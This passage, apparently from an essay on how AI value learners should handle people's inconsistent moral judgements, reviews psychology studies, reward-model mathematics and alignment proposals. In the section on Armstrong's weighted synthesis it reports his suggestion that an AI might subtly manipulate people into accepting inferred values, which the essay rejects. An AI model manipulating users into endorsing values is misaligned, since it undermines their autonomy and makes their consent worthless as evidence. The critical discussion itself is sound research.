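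Cushman and Greene (2011) connect these experiments with other evidence that people often make up principles after the fact to fit verdicts they already have. But people don't do this for all their moral judgements. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, point out that people can give principled reasons for some of their judgements, and that they change some when asked to reason about them.

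Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman argued in 2015 that most students in such experiments aren't dumbfounded. Many don't believe the story's claim that the brother and sister will come to no harm, and others think that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. After excluding participants who had such reasons and interviewing the rest, Royzman and colleagues found only one clearly dumbfounded person in a sample of 53.

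Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people who agree with a reason on a list may not have based their judgement on it. They counted people as relying on a reason only if they had also mentioned it themselves, and in two of their three studies they checked whether people applied it to other cases. By this standard few people had based their judgement on harm, and dumbfounding reappeared. Both sides have a point, because a worry about harm can influence someone who can't state it or apply it consistently.

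A dumbfounded person is inconsistent if they also believe that private acts which harm nobody are always permissible. Otherwise, they have a verdict without an argument, and a learner has no conflict to resolve. An assistant shouldn't treat someone's failure to win a debate with it as a reason to change its record of their judgements.

### Defending a view they never held

People can also give reasons for a view that isn't theirs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in a park a survey of 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, and the other half rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

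Participants filled in the survey on a clipboard. When they turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come away, exposing versions of two statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should.

Participants noticed or later claimed to have suspected 44% of the reversals of principles and 50% of the reversals of current issues. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice, but even when they had chosen an extreme rating of 1 or 9, they missed about 31% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral views in general were no better at noticing than anyone else.

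In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) question whether people are as blind as this suggests. They asked participants to choose the more beautiful of two pictures, and sometimes showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and they widened after swaps whether or not the participants said anything. Some participants admitted afterwards that they had noticed a swap and kept quiet. They may have been too polite to mention it, or thought they had pressed the wrong key.

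This is a serious challenge to the usual interpretation, but it covers only 64 people and judgements about photographs and faces. Hall and colleagues asked participants several times afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong, and few more said yes, especially in the group that saw current issues. Perhaps some had noticed and still didn't admit it, but their arguments would then be no more useful to someone who wants to know what they think.

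Either way, the results are a problem for an assistant that changes a user's judgements to make them consistent. If it replaces the woman's claim about the suit with the opposite claim without telling her, and later reads her the revised list to check that she agrees, she may agree and even explain why. The assistant would then have what looks like her endorsement of a view that it wrote.

### How dissonance theory has held up

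Many of these studies assume that discomfort makes people change their minds. The classic evidence comes from experiments that get people to say something they don't believe. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell another student that a very dull task had been enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 wasn't, so the students who got $1 reduced the conflict by coming to believe what they had said.

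Later researchers usually varied choice instead of money. They had students write an essay against their own view, after either reminding them that they were free to refuse or simply telling them to write it. The reminder was supposed to keep students from excusing the essay as something they had to write. Velleman's evidence for a drive towards consistency comes from experiments of this general kind.

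Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an induced-compliance experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 people and included 3,822 in the main analysis. Most of the laboratories asked students to argue for higher tuition fees. The experiment they based it on had 30 participants and a very large effect (*d* = 2.40).

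The best test of the most popular dissonance experiment did not reproduce its central effect. Students who were free to refuse rated the unpopular policy at 2.60 out of 9 afterwards, and students with no such choice rated it at 2.66, a difference that was not statistically significant (*d* = −0.03). The reminder that they could refuse had worked, since students in the first group felt much freer to do so.

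Writing the essay did make a difference. Students who wrote about an unrelated topic rated the policy at 2.14, lower than either of the other groups (*d* = 0.26 compared with those who were free to refuse). Those who argued against their own view also felt more conflicted. This fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is what matters. But students who spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may simply have found some of them convincing. And among students who freely wrote against their own view, those who felt more uncomfortable were *less* favourable to the policy afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discomfort increased their support for it.

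Vaidis and colleagues tested one method. Their result means that the essay experiments provide little support for the studies of meat or hypocrisy, though it doesn't refute those studies. It is still reasonable to believe that people often dislike noticing their own inconsistencies, but it is much less certain that this dislike explains which thought they change.

### People who don't mind

Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom suspected that results were uneven partly because people differ in how much they want to be consistent. In 1995 they published the Preference for Consistency scale, a questionnaire with 18 statements about wanting to be consistent, wanting to appear consistent to others, and wanting other people to be consistent. Many people had no strong preference. The researchers reported that several well-known effects, including the one with essays and free choice, appeared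 mainly in people with high scores.

This can't explain why the test by Vaidis and colleagues didn't find the essay effect. If only half of people showed the effect, a large experiment would still find about half of it on average. The test's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.04, so the effect among that half could hardly be larger than 0.08, unless everyone else moved in the opposite direction. Culture may also matter, and *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to look for cultural differences in the same data.

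The scale is still useful evidence that the desire for coherence varies, so a learner shouldn't assume that everyone has it to the same degree. But a high score doesn't clearly show that someone wants the learner to put coherence first, because some of the statements are about seeming reliable to other people. Someone can want that without caring whether their views on distant children fit together.

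A strong desire for consistency may also make people easier to steer. Cialdini and colleagues also linked high scores to a greater willingness to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. Almost everyone says yes to Singer's first question, about the child in the pond. A student who badly wants to be consistent may then find it harder to refuse the second step, whether or not the argument is good.

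### Conflict or noise

A learner has to know that a person faced a conflict before asking how they resolved it. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues found that people changed their answer to the same case about 6 to 20% of the time. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and much smaller study, asked each participant similar questions ten times in two weeks, and answers to controversial cases changed about 10 to 18% of the time.

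Changes at this rate can look like conflicts. Suppose the woman would normally answer two related questions consistently, but departs from her usual answer to each with probability *p*, independently. Her answers will seem to conflict whenever exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 11% if *p* is 0.06 and 32% if *p* is 0.20. A learner that asks each question once could therefore find a false conflict in up to a third of such pairs.

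Asking people again will clear up many of these false conflicts. But the changes aren't just random errors, because in both studies people changed their answers more often when they found a case difficult or took longer over it. An unstable answer may therefore mean that someone is torn between two things they care about.

Keswani and colleagues found that, as the sessions went on, the 147 participants with the most stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature of the patients mattered most to them, and less on the others. They may have worked out what they really cared about, or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features and settled for one. Their choices would look more coherent in either case.

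### What the way out costs

If the woman became consistent, her assistant would learn very little about whether she had kept the better judgement. People can become consistent by correcting a mistake, but also by thinking less of a cow, giving up a distinction they can't put into words, or ignoring all but one feature of a patient. The last three are often easier than changing what they do.

Giving away the money would cost the woman £500 now and probably more later, while deciding that charities are useless would cost her nothing. Singer's students raised doubts of this kind too. The assistant can't dismiss such doubts as excuses, because some charities do waste money. On a day when she isn't buying anything, it could ask her what she thinks charities achieve and see whether she gives the same answer. It could also show her good evidence about a particular charity. If she accepts it and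 at once finds a different reason to keep the money, her doubts about charities probably weren't what made her want to buy the suit.

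## How value learners treat inconsistent judgements

The usual way of training AI systems on human preferences automatically makes those preferences more coherent, because it gives every option a single score, and such scores can't represent a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### One score per option

Developers often show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that someone prefers A is 1/(1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%.

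Suppose the woman's assistant drafts three budgets for her, A, B and C, and records 100 of her choices between each pair. She picks A over B 90 times, B over C 90 times, and C over A 60 times.

The best-fitting scores are the ones that make her actual choices most probable. In this model, they are also the scores that predict the right total number of wins for each option. A won 90 times against B and 40 times against C, which makes 130. B won 100 times and C won 70. Scores of about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C reproduce these totals, but they don't reproduce the choices:

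| Choice | What she did | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 60% |
| B over C | 90% | 60% |
| A over C | 40% | 70% |

The model reverses her judgement about A and C, and it turns two strong preferences into weak ones. More data in the same proportions would give the same scores. If she had instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A 70% of the time each, each option would have won 100 comparisons, so all three would have the same score. The model would then treat her as indifferent between the three budgets, even though she has a clear preference within each pair.

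A single score is useful when people contradict themselves through carelessness, because it averages out their mistakes. But carelessness can't explain these choices. If the scores were right, the chance of C beating A at least 60 times in 100 would be less than one in a million. A developer who compared the predictions with the choices would notice the problem, but one who looked only at the scores would think the person had mild, perfectly consistent preferences.

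This method puts coherence above her particular judgements, and would do so even if she had told the assistant that she didn't care about being consistent, because it doesn't take such remarks into account. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that preference orderings record what people choose but not why. The woman's claim that there is no important difference between the pond and the suit is a reason to treat the two cases alike, and it can't be expressed as a score for either case.

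### Models that can keep a cycle

Researchers have also designed models that allow cycles, such as the General Preference Model described in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026). It gives each answer a list of numbers and calculates a separate result for each pair. A simple version can be pictured as a clock face on which each option beats any other that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it. With A at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The model can match all three of the woman's percentages exactly by moving the options around the face and changing their distances from the centre.

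The assistant still has to propose a budget. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as a game between two players, who each propose an answer and try to have theirs preferred. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy. With the woman's percentages, the equilibrium is to propose A four times in nine, B once in nine and C four times in nine. This mixture wins exactly half of its contests against each of the three budgets. The assistant would propose C as often as A, even though C had the lowest Bradley–Terry score.

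The equilibrium takes all three of her judgements into account, but it's strange advice for one person, because she needs one budget and chance would decide which one she got. The method makes more sense for a system that serves many people, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* defines a preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another. In practice, researchers also penalise answers that differ too much from those of the original language model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty leaves only one equilibrium. Where people's preferences don't determine the result, the penalty also makes the original model's tendencies help determine it.

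Researchers are still developing these methods, which haven't replaced single scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, and notes that many methods still rely on formulas like Bradley and Terry's.

A cycle can also come from combining several people's consistent rankings. If one person ranks three budgets A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that learners can't infer from choices between pairs which kinds of people produced such data, and would need rankings of at least three answers.

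In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures within single language models. They had seven open-weight models choose between every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should kill, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. One ranking with random noise couldn't explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better.

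People's answers to the dilemmas about the car fitted three rankings. One accounted for 59% of the choices and protected children and pregnant women. Another accounted for 26% and put doctors and executives ahead of them. The third accounted for the remaining 15% and followed neither pattern. Because the answers came from many people, the rankings may reflect differences between groups rather than conflicts within any one person. But a learner that kept only one ranking would probably lose the minority's view.

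Mixtures don't always reflect competing values. One model placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another, which is confusion about Denver's population. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge having no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

A mixture of consistent rankings couldn't explain the woman's budgets either. Each consistent ranking agrees with at most two of her three majority choices, so the percentages for those choices could add up to at most 200, but hers add up to 240. If 100 people had each compared every pair once and produced the same percentages, at least 40 of them would have had circular preferences themselves. A learner can therefore sometimes rule out disagreement between people, or between one person's moods, as the full explanation for a cycle.

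### Armstrong's weighted synthesis

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed a learner that would consult people's second-order desires. It would serve what one person wants now, unlike CEV. He begins with partial preferences, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Each preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it.

The learner would find these preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up according to their weights. Armstrong expects this to usually produce compromises. For example, an altruist with murderous urges might do charity work and play violent online games.

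Meta-preferences, such as Armstrong's example "I want to have consistent preferences", raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. He says higher-level desires need not outweigh lower-level ones, so a strong love for a particular person can prevail over a vague wish to meet some formal standard. This answers Watson's objection that being second-order gives a desire no special authority, because a meta-preference has only as much influence as its weight allows.

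As an illustration, suppose the woman's wish for the suit has a weight of 6 and her wish to help the distant child has a weight of 4. Her desire for consistency has a strength *m* between 0 and 1. She has said that distance doesn't matter, so the designer lets this desire support helping the child. It multiplies the weight of the suit by 1 − *m* and the weight of helping by 1 + *m*. (Armstrong doesn't propose this particular formula.)

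| Strength of her desire for consistency | Weight of the suit | Weight of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The assistant sends the money to the child if *m* is more than 0.2. If the weights had started at 9 and 1, *m* would have to be more than 0.8. In general, the threshold is the difference between the two weights divided by their sum, so when the weights are close, even a modest desire for consistency can determine the outcome.

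But the designer also had to decide which side her desire for consistency should count towards, since the desire itself doesn't favour either. If the designer counted it against the claim that the cases are alike, the assistant would order the suit no matter how strong the desire was.

Armstrong also worries about desires that affect their own weight. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple desire. Suppose it has a weight of 2 and adds 50% to the weight of every simple desire, including itself. Its weight rises to 3, then 4.5, then 6.75, and it soon outweighs everything else. "I want complexity in my values" is also a simple desire, so it could undermine itself. To prevent such loops, Armstrong arranges meta-preferences in levels and lets each one affect only those at lower levels. He also starts with a method of combining preferences that meta-preferences can change only in certain ways.

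He also warns designers that looking for an elegant set of values could be dangerous if it sacrificed things that people care about. This resembles Carlsmith's doubt about preferring simpler curves in ethics, but it applies to the designer's taste as well as the user's.

Even so, Armstrong's learner produces a single utility function. He chooses this form for practical reasons, because he expects utility functions to stay stable when an AI modifies itself and because they are easier to apply to new situations. As a result, even someone with no desire for coherence would end up with coherent values. The woman's desires affect which judgements the learner keeps, but the designer has already decided that the result must be consistent.

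People might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if an AI told people what they really preferred, they would almost always say no, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving people in the process, and says that if the result were safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the result instead, and pointed out that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. The reader is right, because if the AI had manipulated people into accepting the result, their acceptance would be no evidence that it was correct.

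### People with bad second-order desires

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, objects that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. For example, a man might wish he felt less sympathy for foreigners so that his feelings would fit his politics. Armstrong's method would then give his sympathy less weight, though it may be the best part of his views. A strong desire for coherence would make this worse.

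Dai would worry less if the value learner served someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. But a person who wants to work out their values by doing philosophy seems to need an AI that can do philosophy too, and Dai doubts that ordinary machine learning can produce one. Dai also thinks that if there is a moral truth, people's meta-preferences may lead them to conclusions that can't all be right.

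Armstrong replies that when people have terrible meta-preferences, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He aims for an adequate result, which he expects a philosopher might find understandable but a little ad hoc. He also thinks different people might have different moral truths.

The first reply would help the man who feels sympathy for foreigners, but only if somebody else notices that his meta-preference is terrible, since he wouldn't describe it that way himself. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that attempts to correct people's preferences rely on moral judgements from outside those preferences, whether they consult people's meta-preferences or ignore choices made under the influence of addiction. Armstrong accepts that designers may have to override people in some ways, and asks only that they know when they are doing it. His learner therefore doesn't simply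 follow the person's own views about their desires.

A learner also has to find out what those views are. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can infer a person's deeper values from their choices. It uses Frankfurt's distinction and treats deep values as second-order desires. In one example, a patient picks doctors who explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. A good assistant would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but a poor one might recommend only family doctors.

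In the experiment, the models read 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a value always appeared with a superficial feature. For example, a user might always choose the option that avoided harm and used formal language. The test question then separated the two, so the model had to predict whether the user would give up the value or the formality. Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, and every model did so less than half the time. Telling them to follow the value helped, but they still did so less than half the time.

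The earlier choices fitted both explanations equally well, so a model that followed the formal language didn't contradict the evidence. If it made a mistake, it misjudged what people usually care about. Deep values also aren't quite Frankfurt's second-order desires, since someone can want to avoid harm without having any desire about that desire. But the result is still a problem for a learner that is supposed to infer what people endorse from their choices, because it could easily end up consistently following something they don't endorse.

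### Coherence as a limit

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat coherence as a constraint. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of the person's identity, and abstract values. Their system tries to improve the person's well-being, but only through courses of action that keep conflict between these layers below a limit. In their example, someone earns money to support their family but works so much that the family suffers. The person could restore coherence by changing the practical goal so that it serves the family again.

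At each moment, the system measures how far the layers disagree about what to do. It adds up these disagreements over time and may discount later ones by a factor γ. The total must not exceed a tolerance ε. For example, if the woman's layers disagree by 0.3 a day for ten days and the tolerance is 2, the total without discounting is 3, so the assistant must do something else. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, the total is about 1.95, and the assistant may carry on.

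A tolerance allows some conflict but limits how much. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they haven't settled how large the tolerance should be or how to measure the layers. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch with no experiments.

The limit also compares layers with each other, so it could miss the woman's problem. Her three claims may all belong to her abstract values. If those values as a whole recommend the same purchase as her short-term wants, the system will measure no conflict.

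If the system does find a conflict, it could reduce it by making her care less about distant children. Kanwal and Tran try to prevent this with further limits. One restricts how much and how quickly the system may change someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under another policy. Another requires the person to approve of the outcome at the end. But the system may have helped shape the person who gives that approval, the difficulty that *Brave New World* raised for Frankfurt. The main protection is therefore the restriction on influence, which depends on choosing a sensible policy for comparison.

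Another problem is that the formula counts all conflict between the layers, including conflict from before the person met the assistant. Someone who starts with a lot of conflict could exceed the tolerance unless the assistant changes them quickly. Limiting only the conflict that the assistant adds would be safer, and would fit better with Kanwal and Tran's description of ε as the amount the system may induce.

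### Principles that judgements can change

Other designers give language models written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and further training rewards the answers that an AI judge rates as following them best. Brophy compares this to wide reflective equilibrium, because both involve repeated criticism and adjustment. But he complains that as of 2025, the adjustment went only from principles to answers, so a convincing judgement about a case couldn't change the principles.

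Brophy suggests several remedies. A model could regularly revise its principles in light of new cases, or several models with different moral theories could argue with each other. Developers could also ask a model whether its answers to a certain kind of question had changed, and why a reasonable person might have changed their mind. He hasn't tested any of these, and he accepts that the real reflection would come from the designers, since he doesn't think a language model's outputs are beliefs.

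The same complaint would apply to an assistant that always corrected the woman's particular judgements to fit her principles. If she rejects what a principle about distance implies about her suit, her rejection should count against the principle.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. Under it, Claude should take moral intuitions seriously as evidence even when they resist systematic justification, so it shouldn't discard a judgement just because no principle explains it. The formal model of reflective equilibrium discarded a judgement in this way when it reversed one about the trolley problem to get a simpler theory.

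This instruction allows other evidence to outweigh intuitions. It concerns how Claude should think about ethics, but an assistant that learns someone's values has to apply the idea to that person's intuitions. The woman's feeling that she may spend her own wages on clothes is evidence about what she values, even if the assistant doesn't share the feeling and she can't defend it.

### Choosing labels that fit together

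Some new training methods use coherence in place of human judgement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents Internal Coherence Maximization, a method for training models on tasks that people find hard to judge. A language model labels its own examples as true or false, and the method looks for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another.

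The method starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the other labels.
2. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the best score.
3. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

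The score rewards predictable labels and subtracts a penalty for contradictions. The rules against contradiction are very simple. One, for example, is that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

Wen and colleagues trained models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Accuracy with self-made labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
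|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Picking the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each example) |

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

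These impressive results show that looking for coherence can recover much of what a model has already learned, but consistency alone doesn't pick out the right labels. One of Wen and colleagues' examples has four statements. The first says that lying is more harmless than honesty, the second says the reverse, and the other two make a similar pair about cheating on software tests. Of the 16 ways to label these statements, four avoid contradiction, and one of those four approves of both lying and cheating. The method rejects that labelling because the language model already associates harmlessness with honesty.

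Without the rules against contradiction, the method almost always failed on the task about helpful answers because it gave every example the same label. Those labels were perfectly predictable, as the judgements of someone who approved of everything would be, but they were useless.

Wen and colleagues designed another test that their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. Making the labels more consistent could not have revealed this person's taste, because it was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

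The woman's judgements about the suit may be more like a taste in poems than the answer to a sum. If a method of this kind had to make her three claims consistent, it would make whichever change was most predictable to the language model, and that would depend on what other people have written about charity and drowning children. The method could still be useful if it started with many of her own judgements and wasn't allowed to change them. The model would then fill the gaps, and she could correct its guesses.

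Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which the most coherent answers are those the original model can describe most briefly. Such answers may be reasonable guesses when the model has learned from a lot of relevant text, but they won't reveal an unusual person's values. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several prompting and probing methods for tasks without reliable human labels. All of them went wrong when the examples had a striking feature unrelated to truth, and they were often overconfident about moral questions. If people disagree about a question, a learner that reports one coherent, confident answer hides that disagreement, which is what its user most needs to know about.

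### Whether models can judge consistency

An assistant that points out people's inconsistencies should be able to recognise an inconsistency. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether language models apply a moral theory consistently. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a mother with dementia whose husband has died. For each scenario, they wrote three questions in the spirit of each of three theories, one based on duties, one on outcomes and one on character. They asked three small models these 36 questions and translated the answers into formal logic with help from an AI system and human annotators. They then looked for contradictions between answers about the same scenario and theory.

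The headline contradiction rate of 78% comes from the questions about duty in the dementia scenario, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Some of these contradictions are also doubtful. One question was whether it was right to break the duty of honesty by lying, and another was whether it was right to tell the truth and neglect the duty to protect a vulnerable person. One model answered that the first depended on motives and consequences, and that the second depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as a conflict, but a sensible person could easily give both.

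The experiment is weak evidence that current assistants are too inconsistent to help, because the three models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters and the questions covered only four situations. Chawla and colleagues provide better evidence that models have inconsistent preferences, since they compared many more pairs and checked whether noise could explain the results, but they also tested fairly small models.

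Nokhiz and colleagues go further and argue that a model must be consistent before anyone can align it with human values. But an assistant can see that the woman's three claims conflict even if its own moral views are inconsistent, just as an editor who makes spelling mistakes can find them in other people's work. It does need to give the same verdict about her claims when she words them differently.

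*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test that designers could adapt. A model writes something that depends on a concept, then judges its own writing when asked a related question about the same concept. An assistant could write several pairs of judgements that conflict and several that don't, and later sort them without being told which were which. If it couldn't identify the conflicting pairs it had written, it would have little basis for telling the woman that she had contradicted herself.

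## When coherence should override a judgement

Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's 1884 novel, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He believes that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck, and that he is helping to rob her. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is shocked and sets off in a canoe to report him. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he ever had. Then two men looking for runaways ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth and can't, so he says the man is white, and despises himself for being weak.

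Suppose Huck had an assistant that learned his values and put his principles first. It would find that he holds a principle about property, agrees that it applies to Jim, and is ashamed of not acting on it. It would correct this lapse by reporting Jim, which is worse than anything Huck does on his own.

Bennett (1974) points out in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* that Huck can think of several arguments for turning Jim in but none for protecting him. Huck just feels sick when Jim thanks him. A learner that trusted whichever judgement a person could argue for would therefore report Jim.

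Bennett adds two real people who did worse than Huck. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told his generals that mass murder was hard on decent men and praised them for going through with it. Bennett takes this as evidence that Himmler obeyed moral principles, though wicked ones, against his own sympathies. The theologian Jonathan Edwards taught that sinners deserve eternal torment, and that people in heaven won't pity them because pity wouldn't be fitting. Edwards seems to have felt no conflict, so an assistant looking for inconsistencies would have found nothing to raise with him.

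The slaveholder who believes that all men are created equal has the opposite problem to Huck's. He is comfortable with each sale and punishment, but his principle ought to disturb him. Bennett explains that such principles are worth having because they help people act well when their sympathy fails. After lying to the two men, Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest. That works for Huck because he is kind, but the slaveholder is already doing what comes handiest when he sells and punishes people. An assistant that always sided with judgements about cases would therefore fail the people he owns, just as one that always sided with principles would fail Jim.

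Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did this when he saw men die in the First World War and stopped believing that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett doesn't think we should always follow our sympathies, since a mother may have to hand her screaming child to the doctor despite her sympathy for the child. This is good advice for a person, but a value learner also needs some way to tell which sympathies to trust.

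In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly reads Huck Finn's reluctance to turn Jim in as a response to Jim's being a person. She thinks Huck has noticed on the raft, without ever thinking about it, that Jim is a person much like himself. They share a language and many superstitions, and Huck even finds himself apologising to Jim. Jim's being a person is what makes it wrong to turn him in, so Huck is responding to a moral reason, although he doesn't know it is one. Arpaly contrasts him with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race approaches. Huck's opinions are racist, but his reactions are much less so.

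She contrasts this with Bennett's reading, which she takes to be that Huck is just too soft-hearted to see a man in chains. One way to tell the readings apart is to ask whether Huck would mind just as much if somebody else caught Jim out of his sight. He should if he is responding to Jim as a person, but he shouldn't mind much if he is only squeamish. An assistant could use questions like this to find out what a reaction depends on, even when the person can't explain it.

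Arpaly also describes Ron, who wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish, and he thinks it is wrong to kill Jews but not other people. His judgement about Tamara is right and fits his principle perfectly, but the principle is a bad reason for it. If a learner used that principle to predict his view of a case where the victim isn't Jewish, it could conclude that he approves of murder.

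### Which judgements deserve trust

Some philosophers think principles generally deserve more trust than reactions to cases. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Peter Singer argued that people recoil from pushing a man in front of a trolley, but not from diverting the trolley, because our ancestors lived in small groups where violence was always close and personal. Nobody could kill by flipping a switch, so we never evolved a strong reaction to it. Singer thinks this explanation doesn't justify treating the two acts differently and gives us good reason to distrust the reaction. We could have the same reason to distrust the feeling that we owe less to people far away, since for most of human history nobody could save a child on another continent.

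In "Revisionary Intuitionism" (2008), Michael Huemer argues that emotion, culture and self-interest easily bias judgements about particular cases. He is also wary of mid-level principles, such as "stealing is wrong", because people tend to generalise from too few examples. He puts most trust in abstract, formal principles, such as the transitivity of "better than", because it is hard to see what bias would lead people to accept them.

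Huemer's view doesn't favour Huck's conscience, because a rule about property is the kind of principle that people apply too broadly. But the principles Huemer trusts most settle few moral questions. A slaveholder can have transitive preferences and keep all his slaves. Criticising him requires a principle about who deserves equal treatment, and he can restrict such a principle to suit himself.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that morality depends on principles at all. He argues that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If you lend me a book, I normally have a reason to give it back. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, I may have no reason to return it to you. On this view, principles are at best reminders of what often matters. Huck's principle fails in the way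 Dancy would expect, because the property Huck is supposed to return is a man.

Dancy can say that the slaveholder is also wrong, since he overlooks reasons he could see if he looked. But the slaveholder will reply that he has looked, and Dancy can't answer by showing that the slaveholder has broken a principle. Particularism would also make value learning harder, because the learner has to predict judgements about cases its user has never considered. It could still learn which facts usually matter to someone, as long as it treated its predictions as guesses.

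The most common reply to Singer is that principles have suspect causes too. Huck got his principles from a slave-owning society and never questioned them. Someone may, because they like simple rules, find it obvious that only the numbers matter in the trolley cases. Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that people who use evolution to discredit some of their values will find it hard to avoid discrediting all of them.

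This reply works against a general rule that principles beat cases, but some explanations of a judgement still discredit it more than others. One useful test is whether the person would accept the cause of the judgement as a reason for it. The slaveholder's income explains much of his comfort with slavery. He wouldn't accept a thief's defence that theft pays well, so by his own standards his comfort is poor evidence. Huck's reluctance comes from getting to know Jim, which most people would consider a good way to learn how to treat somebody.

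### The dispute among economists

Economists who advise governments have a similar problem. They usually want policies to give people what they prefer, but people's choices conflict. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students given a coffee mug would typically sell it for $7.12, while students offered a choice between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

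Many economists respond by trying to work out what people would choose if they had full information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a version in 2001 in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who earlier gave conflicting answers to questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits a model of common biases to the answers, removes the biases, and follows the preferences that remain. A value learner could easily do the same.

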